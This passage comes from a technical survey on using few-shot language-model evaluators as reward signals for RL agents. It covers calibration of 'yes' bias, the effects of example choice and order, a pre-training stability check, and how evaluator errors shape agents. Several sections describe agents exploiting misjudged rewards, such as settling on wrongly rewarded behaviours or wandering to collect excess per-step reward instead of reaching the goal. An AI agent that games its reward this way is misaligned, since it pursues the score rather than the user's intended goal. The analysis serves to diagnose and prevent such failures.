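The behaviour and the evaluator's score for it haven't changed, but the corrected score has fallen from a clear "yes" to a toss-up. With parsed rewards, the agent now has to beat its own recent average to earn anything. At the very start, the correction raises low scores instead. If the average is 0.05, a behaviour that the evaluator scores at 0.10 gets a corrected score of 0.68 and a reward of 1, only because the others scored lower on average.

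Within one batch, every log-odds score moves by the same amount, so the shift would not affect a learning algorithm that only compares episodes from the same batch. But many algorithms reuse stored rewards, so they would mix scores from different stages. If the evaluator judges every step, the falling scores would also make long episodes look worse than short ones.

A running average, which Zhou and colleagues propose for cases that arrive in sequence, only delays the problem. After ten batches that average 0.3 and ten that average 0.8, the running average is 0.55 and the corrected score is 0.77, which will keep falling as more good batches arrive.

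Statisticians have studied changing mixes as *label shift*, in which the shares of the classes change but the cases within each class look the same as before. According to *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026), the usual corrections assume a batch of cases and don't address a mix that keeps changing.

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested one such correction on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over listed options instead of text. They first recorded the average probability Jev gave each option on a set of unlabelled cases. When the mix of cases changed, an algorithm estimated each option's new share by repeating two steps. For each case, it multiplied each option's probability by the ratio of that option's estimated new share to its recorded average, then rescaled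 the results to sum to one. It then averaged these probabilities across cases to get the next estimate. Without labels, this reduced the mismatch between Jev's confidence and its accuracy by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech. It had no clear effect on three other datasets, and recalibrating with labelled cases helped far more.

Used as a reward, this correction would err in the opposite direction to batch calibration. As the agent improved, the correction would raise the scores of all its behaviours, including the bad ones. For example, if the recorded share of "yes" is 0.3 and the new estimate is 0.8, a score of 0.80 rises to 0.97. The same increase may be right for a classifier, since an uncertain case is more likely to be good when most cases are good.

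### Measuring the tilt on a fixed set

The simplest remedy is to compute the average once, on a fixed reference set of behaviours, and use the same correction throughout training. A given behaviour then gets the same score even as the agent changes. The developer only needs to recompute the average after changing the prompt or the language model.

The reference set should contain about as many good behaviours as bad ones, or the correction will remove part of the evaluator's legitimate judgement. In the Ultimatum Game, we can build such a set without any labels. With \$10 at stake and offers in whole dollars, there are 11 possible offers, from \$0 to \$10. Pairing each offer with "accept" and "reject" gives 22 behaviours. For any user with a cut-off, exactly one of the two actions is right for each offer, so 11 of the 22 behaviours should get a "yes". If the evaluator's average on this set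 is well above 0.5, it probably tilts toward "yes".

Negotiations have no such symmetry, so the user would have to label a few dozen of them, preferably from different stages of training. At that point, it makes sense to use the labels directly to choose the threshold that produces the fewest false rewards.

A fixed correction may become inaccurate as the agent learns. The agent changes how often good and bad behaviour occur, but it also finds new kinds of behaviour, and the tilt may be different for those. Iqbal and colleagues' experiments can't show how serious this problem is, because they changed the mix of good and bad behaviour by resampling the same test cases.

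### Tilts that vary from case to case

Every correction so far subtracts one constant. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats several known biases of language-model judges, such as a preference for longer answers, as errors on particular groups of cases and corrects each group separately. A developer who suspects that an evaluator favours long negotiations would need a correction like this, because subtracting a constant lowers the scores of long and short negotiations by the same amount.

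The tilt also varies if the prompt does. Some systems choose new examples for every case, usually the labelled cases most similar to it. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* estimates a separate correction for each such prompt from how unexpected its labels are. If $x_j$ is the $j$-th example and $y_j$ its label, then

$$\text{surprise}_j = -\ln p(y_j \mid x_j, \text{ the examples before it}).$$

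A "yes" has a surprise of 0.11 if the model had given it a probability of 0.9, and 1.61 if the model had given it 0.2. In tests on four datasets, the more surprising a label was, the further it moved the model's later answers toward that label. A small neural network, trained on labelled cases, uses the sequence of surprises to compute how much to adjust each answer. These adjustments raised average accuracy by 4.59 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 3.54 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

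The benefit disappears when the evaluator's prompt is fixed. The surprises depend only on the examples, so the network would compute the same adjustment for every episode. The developer can get a constant adjustment with less work by using a fixed reference set.

Subtracting a tilt can backfire when the examples are chosen for their similarity to the new case. If the three most similar labelled cases are all "yes", the tilt toward "yes" is mostly evidence that the new case is a "yes" too. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) warns that removing it can lower both accuracy and the reliability of the probabilities.

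In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) tested whether the known label biases explain why some classifiers give the same answer to nearly everything. Two language models read five-line extracts from computer logs and decided whether each extract showed a fault. Half of the extracts did. The prompt contained no examples, two fixed examples, or the three most similar labelled extracts. The two models, three kinds of prompt and four datasets made 24 combinations. A combination counted as skewed if the model reported a fault in fewer than 15% or more than 85% of extracts.

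| Examples in the prompt | Skewed, no correction | Skewed, contextual calibration | Skewed, batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three most similar | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Neither correction helped much, and contextual calibration skewed two combinations that had been fine. Similar examples removed the problem entirely. Patel and colleagues conclude that similar examples have an effect that correcting a fixed label preference can't reproduce.

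Batch calibration failed here, oddly, although it balanced all 45 of Guo and Yuan's cases. It may have failed because subtracting an average balances the answers only if about half the cases lie above it. If a few extracts score extremely low and the rest are bunched slightly above the average, nearly all will still count as faults. On one of the four datasets, the five-line extracts also often cut off the relevant evidence, which no correction can restore.

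The result supports showing the evaluator past episodes similar to the one it is judging. This requires many labelled episodes and longer prompts. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which Patel and colleagues tested separately, adding the similar extracts raised the cost of 1,000 judgements from \$0.94 to \$2.15. They excluded the extract being judged from the search but not near-copies of it, so some of the benefit may come from those near-copies.

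### Simpler measures and what they cost

A developer who can't read the option probabilities can still change the prompt. The table compares the cost of the measures for 10,000 episodes with one verdict each.

| Measure | Extra evaluator calls |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples | 0 |
| Contextual calibration with three empty inputs | 3 |
| Domain-context calibration with 20 random texts | 20 |
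| Batch calibration | 0 |
| Fixed reference set of 22 behaviours | 22 |
| Averaging over four orders of the examples | 30,000 |
| Averaging over three sets of examples | 20,000 |

Balancing the labels adds no computation and is worth doing, but it doesn't correct for the order of the examples or the model's own preference for a word. To average over orders, the evaluator judges each episode several times with the same examples in different positions. With four examples, four rotations put each one last exactly once. If one order adds 1.5 to the log-odds and another subtracts 1.5, averaging the two log-odds cancels the tilt from order.

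In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of averaging over orders for a related problem, the order of the answer options. The share of questions that their model got right in every tested order was 10.4 percentage points below its average accuracy. Averaging over two, four and eight random orders reduced this gap to 7.0, 5.0 and 3.5 points. Applying the same correction to every question took far less computation but widened the gap to 12.5 points. They infer that most of the sensitivity differs from question to question. If the same is true of example order, a constant correction won't replace repeated calls.

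But averaging over example orders removes only the part of the tilt that changes with the order. For some pairs of label words, Guo and Yuan's models gave the same one-sided answers in every order. In those cases, a developer would do better to change the label words or subtract the tilt.

Using several sets of examples also averages out the peculiarities of individual examples, but requires more labels. The sets can overlap to reduce the labelling. In *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2026) drew different subsets from the same four examples and averaged the results. Accuracy generally improved with more subsets, but judging 256 cases took 135 seconds with six subsets and 23 seconds with one.

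### When the ranking is wrong

Suppose an evaluator gives log-odds of 1.2 to rejecting \$4.50 and 0.4 to rejecting \$2.50, but the user wants the opposite ranking. Subtracting a constant lowers both scores equally, so any threshold that rewards rejecting \$2.50 also rewards rejecting \$4.50. Averaging over orders or example sets can help if the mistake comes from one unlucky prompt, but not if the evaluator makes it every time.

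Gundem and colleagues show that contextual, domain-context and batch calibration all have this limit. They illustrate it with a two-class problem where a model is right 30% of the time. The best possible shift brings it to 50%, no better than guessing, while reversing its answers and shifting the threshold as well brings it to 80%. Their own method therefore learns a slope $w$ as well as a shift $b$:

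$$\text{corrected log-odds} = w \times \text{log-odds} + b.$$

The method learns the two numbers by leaving some examples out of the prompt and using them as test cases, so it needs no further labels. With eight examples, it raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 24% to 44% in rating film reviews on a five-point scale. Part of the gain came from learning a negative slope for telling "negative" from "very negative".

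With only two answers, though, a positive slope preserves the ranking of behaviours and a negative slope reverses it. Neither helps if the evaluator ranks most behaviours correctly but a few wrongly, and an agent trained on its rewards can learn to favour the misranked ones. The user would have to correct the judgement itself, for instance by adding a misjudged episode to the prompt with the right label and an explanation, or by switching to a better model.

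## How much does the reward change when the examples change?

In the one direct test, swapping the examples changed the reward only modestly. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the three example negotiations for their stubborn negotiator, labelling accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.93 on average. In text classification with newer models, accuracy typically varies by about two percentage points from prompt to prompt, and reordering the same examples affects it nearly as much as choosing new ones. Accuracy varies far more for a few combinations of model and task. It also understates the change, because two prompts can produce the same number of errors on different behaviours.

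### Equal accuracy, different rewards

A user can change which examples the prompt contains, their order, or the wording around them, such as the name of a style or the explanations of the labels. To measure the effect of any of these, a developer can run two versions of the prompt on the same fixed list of behaviours and compare the results:

- *Label agreement* is the share of behaviours that get the same parsed reward from both prompts.
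- *Score correlation* is the correlation between the two sets of log-odds. A tilt that adds the same amount to every score doesn't affect it.
- *Preference agreement* is the share of pairs of behaviours for which both prompts favour the same one. The most useful pairs are actions the agent could have taken in the same situation, since the agent learns from the difference between their rewards.

Label agreement can be high by accident. If two prompts each reward 90% of behaviours, but independently of each other, they still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

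$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_c}{1 - A_c}$$

Here $A$ is the observed agreement and $A_c$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In this made-up case from the \$10 game, the user wants the responder to reject offers under \$3. Each prompt's column gives the parsed reward for rejecting the offer, then for accepting it.

| Offer | User wants | Prompt A (reject, accept) | Prompt B (reject, accept) |
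|---|---|---|---|
| \$1 | reject | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| \$2 | reject | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| \$4 | accept | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| \$5 | accept | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

With either prompt, the model gets six of the eight rewards right, a labelling accuracy of 0.75. But the two sets of rewards match for only four of the eight behaviours, which gives a kappa of 0, and they favour the same action for only one of the four offers. With prompt A, the agent has no reason to take \$4 or \$5, while with prompt B it learns to take both, but also the \$2 that the user finds insulting.

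Two prompts that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of behaviours. The evaluator that Ahmad and colleagues tested comes close to the invented case. On their first dataset, it agreed with people about equally often whether the prompt used the mostly "yes" examples or one of the balanced sets. But it accepted 172 of the 200 answers with the mostly "yes" examples and 110 with the balanced set, so the two prompts must have disagreed on at least 62 answers, or 31%.

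In the bargaining experiment, GPT-3 and the small supervised network were about equally accurate at judging whether a negotiation was versatile, but agents trained on the network's rewards did much worse. The network answered "no" 96% of the time. This made it fairly accurate, because about 70% of the agent's negotiations were not versatile, but it left the agent with almost no rewards to learn from.

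### Changing the prompt for a stubborn negotiator

Kwon and colleagues varied only the prompt for the stubborn style. They changed one part at a time and measured labelling accuracy over three seeds.

| Part changed | Variants | Average labelling accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | original prompt | 0.97 |
| Example negotiations | three new ones with mixed labels, all "yes" or all "no" | 0.93 |
| Name of the style | "headstrong", "obstinate", "froward" | 0.91 |
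| Explanations | two other plausible sets, or none | 0.79 |

The supervised network scored 0.58, so every kind of variation still beat it on average. The negotiation result is surprising because two of the three new sets of examples had only one label. If 0.93 is a plain average over the three sets, none of them can have scored below 0.79. In Liu's later experiment with dogs and cats, by contrast, base models given prompts with a single label got nearly every case of the other class wrong. The results probably differ because Kwon and colleagues' prompt still named the style and explained each label, so the evaluator didn't depend on the labels to determine what "stubborn" meant.

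This also fits the larger drop when the explanations changed. With an average of 0.79, one of those variants could have scored as low as 0.37. Even the average drop might make an agent much worse, since agents were far worse with GPT-2 as the evaluator, where labelling accuracy dropped slightly less.

Results from one style can't show that few-shot rewards are robust in general, and stubbornness was an easy style to test. The evaluator already labelled stubborn negotiations almost perfectly, so few of them can have been uncertain enough for a different example to change the label. Using three seeds makes the averages a little more reliable, but only for this style. The new sets changed both the negotiations and the label counts, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the drop of 0.04. The researchers did not test different orders of the same three negotiations.

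### The same examples in a different order

The best-known evidence on order comes from Zhao and colleagues, who drew ten sets of four labelled film-review sentences and tried every order of each set with the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Reordering the examples could raise accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. Order could matter as much as the choice of sentences, or more. The researchers also tried 14 other prompt formats, such as question-and-answer and imitation web pages. Some were better on average, but accuracy varied widely across example sets in all of them. The variation persisted with 16 examples and could also occur in larger versions of GPT-3.

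*Order Matters* separates the effect of order from the effect of selection more carefully. Swapping one set of examples for another usually changes the order too, so the paper first puts every set in a default order. For classification, it groups the examples by label and sorts them alphabetically. An "order" is then a fixed shuffle of the default, such as "third, first, fourth, second", which can be applied to any set.

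For each model and task, the researchers combined ten example sets with ten shuffles and tested all 100 prompts on the same 500 cases. If $a_{ij}$ is the accuracy with set $i$ and shuffle $j$, then

$$\text{order sensitivity} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i} \operatorname{sd}_j(a_{ij}), \qquad \text{selection sensitivity} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j} \operatorname{sd}_i(a_{ij}).$$

The first formula takes the standard deviation over shuffles within each set and averages it over the sets. The second takes the standard deviation over sets for each shuffle and averages it over the shuffles. The experiment covered 15 models on classification, multiple-choice and mathematics tasks, with 8 to 28 examples in the prompt. The table gives the results overall and for selected models, in percentage points.

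| Model | Order sensitivity | Selection sensitivity | Ratio of selection to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 models | 1.97 | 2.25 | 1.14 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 2.23 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 2.77 | 3.93 | 1.42 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |

Changing the examples moved accuracy only 14% more than reordering them did. The difference was about 9% in classification and 46% in mathematics problems, where the model writes out a solution. GPT-5-nano was the only model in this selection for which order mattered more than the choice of examples, although some small models were more sensitive to order in absolute terms.

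A standard deviation of 1.97 points is a much smaller effect than the GPT-3 result. If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of ten orders would typically be about 6 points apart. But sensitivity was much higher than average in some cases. When the 8-billion-weight Llama model sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, the order sensitivity was 8.8 points and the selection sensitivity was 13.2.

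The two measures also overlap. A shuffle may help one set and hurt another, for instance because it puts a clear example last in the first set and a confusing one last in the second. Such joint effects count towards both measures:

$$\text{order}^2 \approx V_{\text{order}} + V_{\text{joint}}, \qquad \text{selection}^2 \approx V_{\text{set}} + V_{\text{joint}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{order}}$ is the variance from shuffles that are good or bad for every set, and $V_{\text{set}}$ is the variance from sets that are good or bad in every order. The reported averages don't determine how large $V_{\text{joint}}$ is. At one extreme, no shuffle is better than another in general, so $V_{\text{joint}}$ is 1.97² = 3.9 and $V_{\text{set}}$ is only 2.25² − 3.9 = 1.2. The choice of examples then accounts for about a quarter of the variance across prompts, and their arrangement accounts for the rest. At the other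 extreme, there are no joint effects, and the choice of examples accounts for more than half. A user who tries each set in only one order could therefore reject a good set because of an unlucky arrangement.

Example order had little effect in the classification and regression tests in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026). Loss, a measure of prediction error, had a standard deviation across orders of only about 11% of its average. The researchers therefore model only which examples the prompt contains, though they expect order to matter much more for mathematical reasoning. In *Order Matters*, however, order sensitivity was slightly lower on mathematics problems than on most classification tasks.

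### Example choice when the model is an assessor

Search-engine researchers use language models as *relevance assessors*, which decide whether a document answers a query. This task is more like a few-shot reward than sorting news by topic is, because the answer is usually yes or no and each query has its own standard of relevance, much as each user has their own idea of a good negotiation.

Otero and Parapar (2026), in *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one randomly chosen example per query and repeated this ten times. The example helped on average, raising the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.76 to 0.84 on a collection of short passages. But for many individual queries, the score varied substantially with the example drawn. Each user of a few-shot reward is comparable to a single query, so an average over many users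 may be a poor predictor of the reward any one of them will get.

Using only relevant documents as examples worked better than mixing relevant and irrelevant ones. With one example per query, F1 on a collection of long documents was 0.77 instead of 0.70. But F1 doesn't count correct rejections of irrelevant documents, so an assessor that tends to label documents relevant can score well and still produce many of the false acceptances that would mislead an agent. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the advice to balance "yes" and "no" labels.

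Otero and Parapar also tried replacing the examples with a written criterion. One model read the documents that people had judged and described what made a document relevant to the query, and a second model used that description to judge relevance. On long documents, F1 was 0.83 with the description, up from 0.75 with all the judged documents in the prompt. On short passages, the description did slightly worse. Whole negotiations are long, so the method might suit them, but these scores don't show whether it also makes the results depend less on which examples are chosen.

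Changing the examples can change the kind of mistake an assessor makes without changing its overall score much. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, asked models to mark the relevant passages in Wikipedia articles and compared three sets of six examples. With very short example articles, GPT-4.1-mini found 72% of the relevant text, and 62% of the text it marked was relevant. With longer ones, it found 81% of the relevant text, but only 58% of the text it marked was relevant. Its F1 scores were 0.66 with the very short articles and 0.67 with the longer ones.

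On a set of hard cases, the choice of examples mattered much more. With three fixed example sets, GPT-4o-mini's precision was between 0.19 and 0.25. Examples where only a small part of the article was relevant raised it to 0.34, and examples where most of the article was relevant lowered it to 0.16. Saha and colleagues suggest that the first kind teach the model to pick out a short passage and ignore related text around it. By analogy, showing an evaluator a negotiation with only one stubborn move would probably help it detect a single stubborn move in a long negotiation.

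Using more than one example seems to help, up to a point. In a second experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, the evaluator accepted between 53% and 71% of answers, depending on which of five single examples was used. Part of that 18-point spread came from the model that wrote the answers, because it saw the examples too. With four examples, the spread was only about 4 points, excluding the set with mostly "yes" labels. Testing only the best single example would have shown a gain of 16 points over a prompt without examples, but the average gain was 6. *AltRA-Test* (2026) found that results for language-model judges mostly changed little beyond three to five random examples, although two Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen on one dataset.

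Stronger models may depend less on which examples are chosen. In *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-Shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2024) compared several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that the examples influenced GPT-3.5 more. With well-chosen examples, GPT-3.5 outperformed some versions of GPT-4. Yoshida recommends testing every model separately, including minor updates.

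Rewording the instructions can change a model's judgments even when the examples stay the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models as judges on 880 items, each with two differently worded versions of the same instruction. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the effect met the paper's threshold for being practically meaningful. Within one family of models, size did not predict stability.

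### Searching for a good order

A user could search for a good order. *Order Matters* tested up to 128 shuffles on a separate set of labelled cases and kept the best. For classification, 16 to 32 shuffles were enough to reach 98% of the best order's accuracy, and about 250 labelled cases were enough to compare them. The Llama model that did badly on encyclopedia entries rose from an average of 33% to 64%. But a good order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than a random order for another, so a user would have to repeat the search for each new task.

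Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, search more systematically. They give each example $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and build an order by drawing one example at a time, with probability

$$P(\text{next is } i) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_{j \text{ not yet placed}} e^{\theta_j}}.$$

The search repeatedly draws a batch of orders, tests them on labelled cases, keeps the best fifth, and adjusts the scores to make similar orders more likely. The most flexible version combines four such sets of scores. The table gives average accuracy over five classification tasks for two models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

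| How the order was chosen | Qwen2.5, 4 examples | Qwen2.5, 16 examples | Llama 3.1, 4 examples | Llama 3.1, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reordering | 71.2 | 73.4 | 70.7 | 73.5 |
| Most confident answers on average | 71.2 | 73.4 | 71.7 | 74.7 |
| Best of many random orders on labelled cases | 73.6 | 74.7 | 73.3 | 77.0 |
| Batorski and Swoboda's search | 74.1 | 76.5 | 73.5 | 78.7 |

With four examples there are only 24 orders, so trying them at random does nearly as well as the systematic search. Choosing the order that makes the model most confident needs no labels, but it barely helps. The gains also depend on the task. The search improved accuracy on film reviews by less than one point, but with four examples it raised Qwen2.5's accuracy at classifying sentences as subjective or objective from 65.9% to 73.1%.

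These methods don't suit someone who chose few-shot rewards to avoid labelling. Comparing example orders reliably takes a few hundred labelled cases. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, the small supervised network trained on that many labelled negotiations was as accurate as GPT-3. A user with only a few dozen labels would do better using them to check how stable the reward is.

### A stability check before training

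Before training starts, a developer can measure how much the reward depends on the prompt:

1. Choose a fixed list of behaviours, including alternative actions in the same situation.
2. Write several example sets, and put each set in several orders.
3. Record the log-odds of "yes" for every behaviour with every prompt.
4. Calculate how much of the variance comes from the sets and how much from the orders.

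*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes generalizability theory, the statistical theory behind such checks. It distinguishes variation that moves all scores up or down from variation that changes their ranking. A developer can often correct a shift in all scores by setting a new threshold, but a change in ranking alters which behaviour the agent learns to choose.

This made-up check uses three example sets, each in two orders, and two behaviours. The "average" column shows the tilt. The "gap" is the log-odds for accepting minus the log-odds for rejecting. It should be positive because the user wants the responder to accept \$4.50.

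| Set | Order | Accepts \$4.50 | Rejects \$4.50 | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 2.5 | −1.7 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| 1 | second | 3.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 2 | first | 0.3 | −1.9 | −0.8 | 2.2 |
| 2 | second | 1.7 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | first | −1.9 | −2.1 | −2.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | second | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

To split the variance of the gap, first calculate its variance over the two orders within each set. This is 0.08 in all three sets, so the variance from order is 0.08. Next, average the gap within each set, which gives 4, 2 and 0, with a variance of 4. These averages also vary slightly because of the particular orders tested. With $J$ orders per set, the correction is

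$$V_{\text{set}} = \operatorname{var}(\text{set averages}) - \frac{V_{\text{order}}}{J} = 4 - \frac{0.08}{2} = 3.96.$$

The choice of examples therefore accounts for 98% of the variance in the gap. For the "average" column, the same calculation gives 0.80 for sets and 1.28 for orders, so order accounts for 62% of the variance in the tilt. (In this design, joint effects of set and order count as order.)

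Averaging over orders would reduce the tilt but would not widen set 3's gap, which is close to zero in either order. To widen it, the user could look for what sets 1 and 2 contain that set 3 lacks, perhaps an example near the cut-off. With parsed rewards, the agent learns to accept under only three of the six prompts. The second order of set 1 rewards both actions, and both orders of set 3 reward neither.

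A realistic check might use five sets of examples, each in four orders, and test them on the 22 behaviours of the \$10 game with whole-dollar offers. That takes 440 calls, compared with 10,000 for a training run with one verdict per episode. Five sets give only a rough estimate of how much the reward varies between sets. If the set averages are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value.

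If the evaluator samples its answers or reasons before answering, the developer should also repeat each prompt, because some of the variation will be random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same responses 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeats. Repeats alone are not enough, because an evaluator can give the same answer every time to one prompt and a different answer to another.

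The check shows which labels would be most useful, without requiring the user to label every behaviour. If the reward for an offer of \$3.20 changes with the example set, the user can label that case and add it to the prompt. But the check can't detect a mistake that the evaluator makes with every prompt. If none of the example sets distinguishes a percentage limit from a fixed amount, the evaluator may apply the same wrong rule with all of them, and the reward won't change.

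## What do the evaluator's errors do to the agent?

The harm to the agent depends more on which behaviours the evaluator misjudges than on how many errors it makes. An agent can learn well even if the evaluator misses many good behaviours, but it can also settle on a single bad behaviour that the evaluator keeps rewarding. Several of the experiments below trained agents, so this evidence is more direct than the evidence on label bias. However, few of them varied the examples in the prompt.

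An evaluator's mistakes accumulate during training. Its prompt stays the same, so a behaviour that gets the wrong reward once will usually get it every time. The agent's behaviour also determines what the evaluator sees, and the agent produces more of whatever was rewarded. A classifier, by contrast, works through cases that somebody else has chosen, and a mistake on one case has no effect on the next.

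Suppose 10% of an agent's episodes are good at the start, and the evaluator rewards 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Suppose also training removes every behaviour that gets no reward and keeps the rest in their original proportions.

| Share of the agent's episodes | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good and rewarded | 9% | 67% |
| Good but not rewarded | 1% | 0% |
| Bad but rewarded | 4.5% | 33% |
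| Bad and not rewarded | 85.5% | 0% |
| Labelling accuracy | 94.5% | 67% |

The evaluator is the same in both columns, but its labelling accuracy has dropped by more than 27 points because the easy cases are gone. The missed rewards did little harm, since the agent found other good behaviours that earned a reward. Wrongly rewarded behaviours now make up a third of what the agent does. A real agent could end up much worse, because it may settle on whichever rewarded behaviour is easiest to produce.

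### When labelling accuracy misleads

In one of Kwon and colleagues' experiments, the agents were much more accurate than GPT-3's labels. The experiment used four classic two-player games, including Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt named an objective, such as equality, and asked GPT-3, without giving examples, which of a game's four outcomes met it. The agent then picked one outcome for both players. Labelling accuracy averaged 0.61, while agent accuracy averaged 0.88.

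The agents did better than the evaluator because they needed only one correct outcome, while the evaluator had to find all of them. In the researchers' version of Chicken, the four outcomes pay the two players 2 and 2, 1 and 3, 3 and 1, or 0 and 0. The first three are Pareto-optimal, meaning neither player can gain without the other losing. An evaluator that approves only the first outcome mislabels two of the four, but an agent trained on its labels still picks a correct outcome. An evaluator that approves all four mislabels only one, but its labels don't train an agent to avoid the outcome where both players get nothing.

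The gap between labelling accuracy (0.61) and agent accuracy (0.88) somewhat exaggerates how well the agents tolerate the evaluator's errors. Kwon and colleagues scored labelling harshly, giving zero to any answer that included a wrong outcome. The agents' task was also easy, since an agent choosing at random in Chicken would pick a Pareto-optimal outcome 75% of the time. When the prompt named no objective, labelling accuracy was 0.19 and agent accuracy was still 0.54.

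On the versatile style, the small supervised network's labels were about as accurate as GPT-3's, but the agents trained on its rewards were much worse. The network answered "no" 96% of the time, although about 30% of the negotiations were versatile. Even if every "yes" was correct, it rewarded at most 4 of every 30 versatile negotiations, or 13%.

GPT-2 is a less extreme case. Across the four styles, it labelled 24 percentage points more accurately than the network, but the agents it rewarded did no better than the network's. This is another reason to count false rewards and missed rewards separately, on behaviour that the agent currently produces.

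### A constant tilt and the length of an episode

Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, and an evaluator adds a reward at every step that is always 0.05 too high. If every episode lasts 50 steps, the error adds 2.5 to each episode's total and doesn't change which behavior earns the most. But if reaching the goal ends the episode, the error can make avoiding the goal earn more than reaching it, because longer episodes collect more of the excess reward.

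| Behaviour | Steps | Reward for the goal | Added by the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the goal | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Wanders until time runs out | 50 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Wandering earns the agent more reward than going to the goal once the time limit exceeds 25 steps. Discounting later rewards can prevent this. With a discount factor of 0.9, going to the goal is worth about 0.86 and wandering about 0.50. But a reward 20 steps away then counts for only 12% of its value, so the agent may never learn a task that takes that long.

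An error in the other direction, where the evaluator scores each step too low, makes the agent end the episode early. If every step scores 0.05 too low and the goal is 30 steps away, reaching it gives a total reward of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while ending the episode after one step gives −0.05. An evaluator that judges each negotiation once, at the end, avoids both problems because it adds its error only once per episode.

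Researchers met the same problem in adversarial imitation learning, where a network estimates the probability $D$ that a behaviour came from an expert and the agent receives a reward based on $D$. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects *survival bias* and *termination bias*. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) traces them to the choice of formula:

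- $-\ln(1-D)$ is always positive, so the agent gains by keeping the episode going, whatever the network thinks of its behaviour.
- $\ln D$ is always negative, so every extra step costs something.
- $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$ can have either sign.

The last formula is the log-odds of $D$, and the same comparison applies to the ways of reading a language model's answer. Parsed rewards of 0 or 1 and option probabilities are never negative, so an evaluator that gives them at every step encourages long episodes even without a tilt. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, which encourages short episodes. Log-odds avoid both effects as long as zero is the border between good and bad steps, but a tilt moves that border.

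*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* notes that in tasks where an agent mainly has to stay alive, it can often succeed with any reward that is always positive. Success in such a task is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator is good.

### Rewarding the change in a score

A different remedy is to reward the agent for improving its situation rather than for being in a good one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer player that earns a reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. If the player gained a point for reaching the ball and lost that point on leaving it, touching the ball repeatedly would earn nothing overall.

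*Potential-based shaping* makes this precise. Let $\Phi(s)$, the *potential*, be a score for how promising situation $s$ is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate scores cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the final situation always has a score of zero, the total shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't change its starting point, so every behaviour earns the same total, and the shaping only provides useful signals earlier.

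A constant error disappears for the same reason. Suppose the true scores of four successive situations are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, and the evaluator rates each one 0.05 too high. With $\gamma = 1$, the changes between them are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4 with or without the error. With a smaller $\gamma$, a small part of the error remains at each step, but the last step offsets this, so the total is the same however long the episode lasts.

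Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that adding $F$ never changes which policies are best. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can change them, unless the developer knows more about the environment. The guarantee has conditions, and some are easy to miss:

- $F$ must use the same discount factor as the agent.
- The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this includes episodes that a time limit cuts short.
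- The score must depend only on the situation. If it depends on past actions, the description of the situation must include them.
- Some other reward must define the goal.

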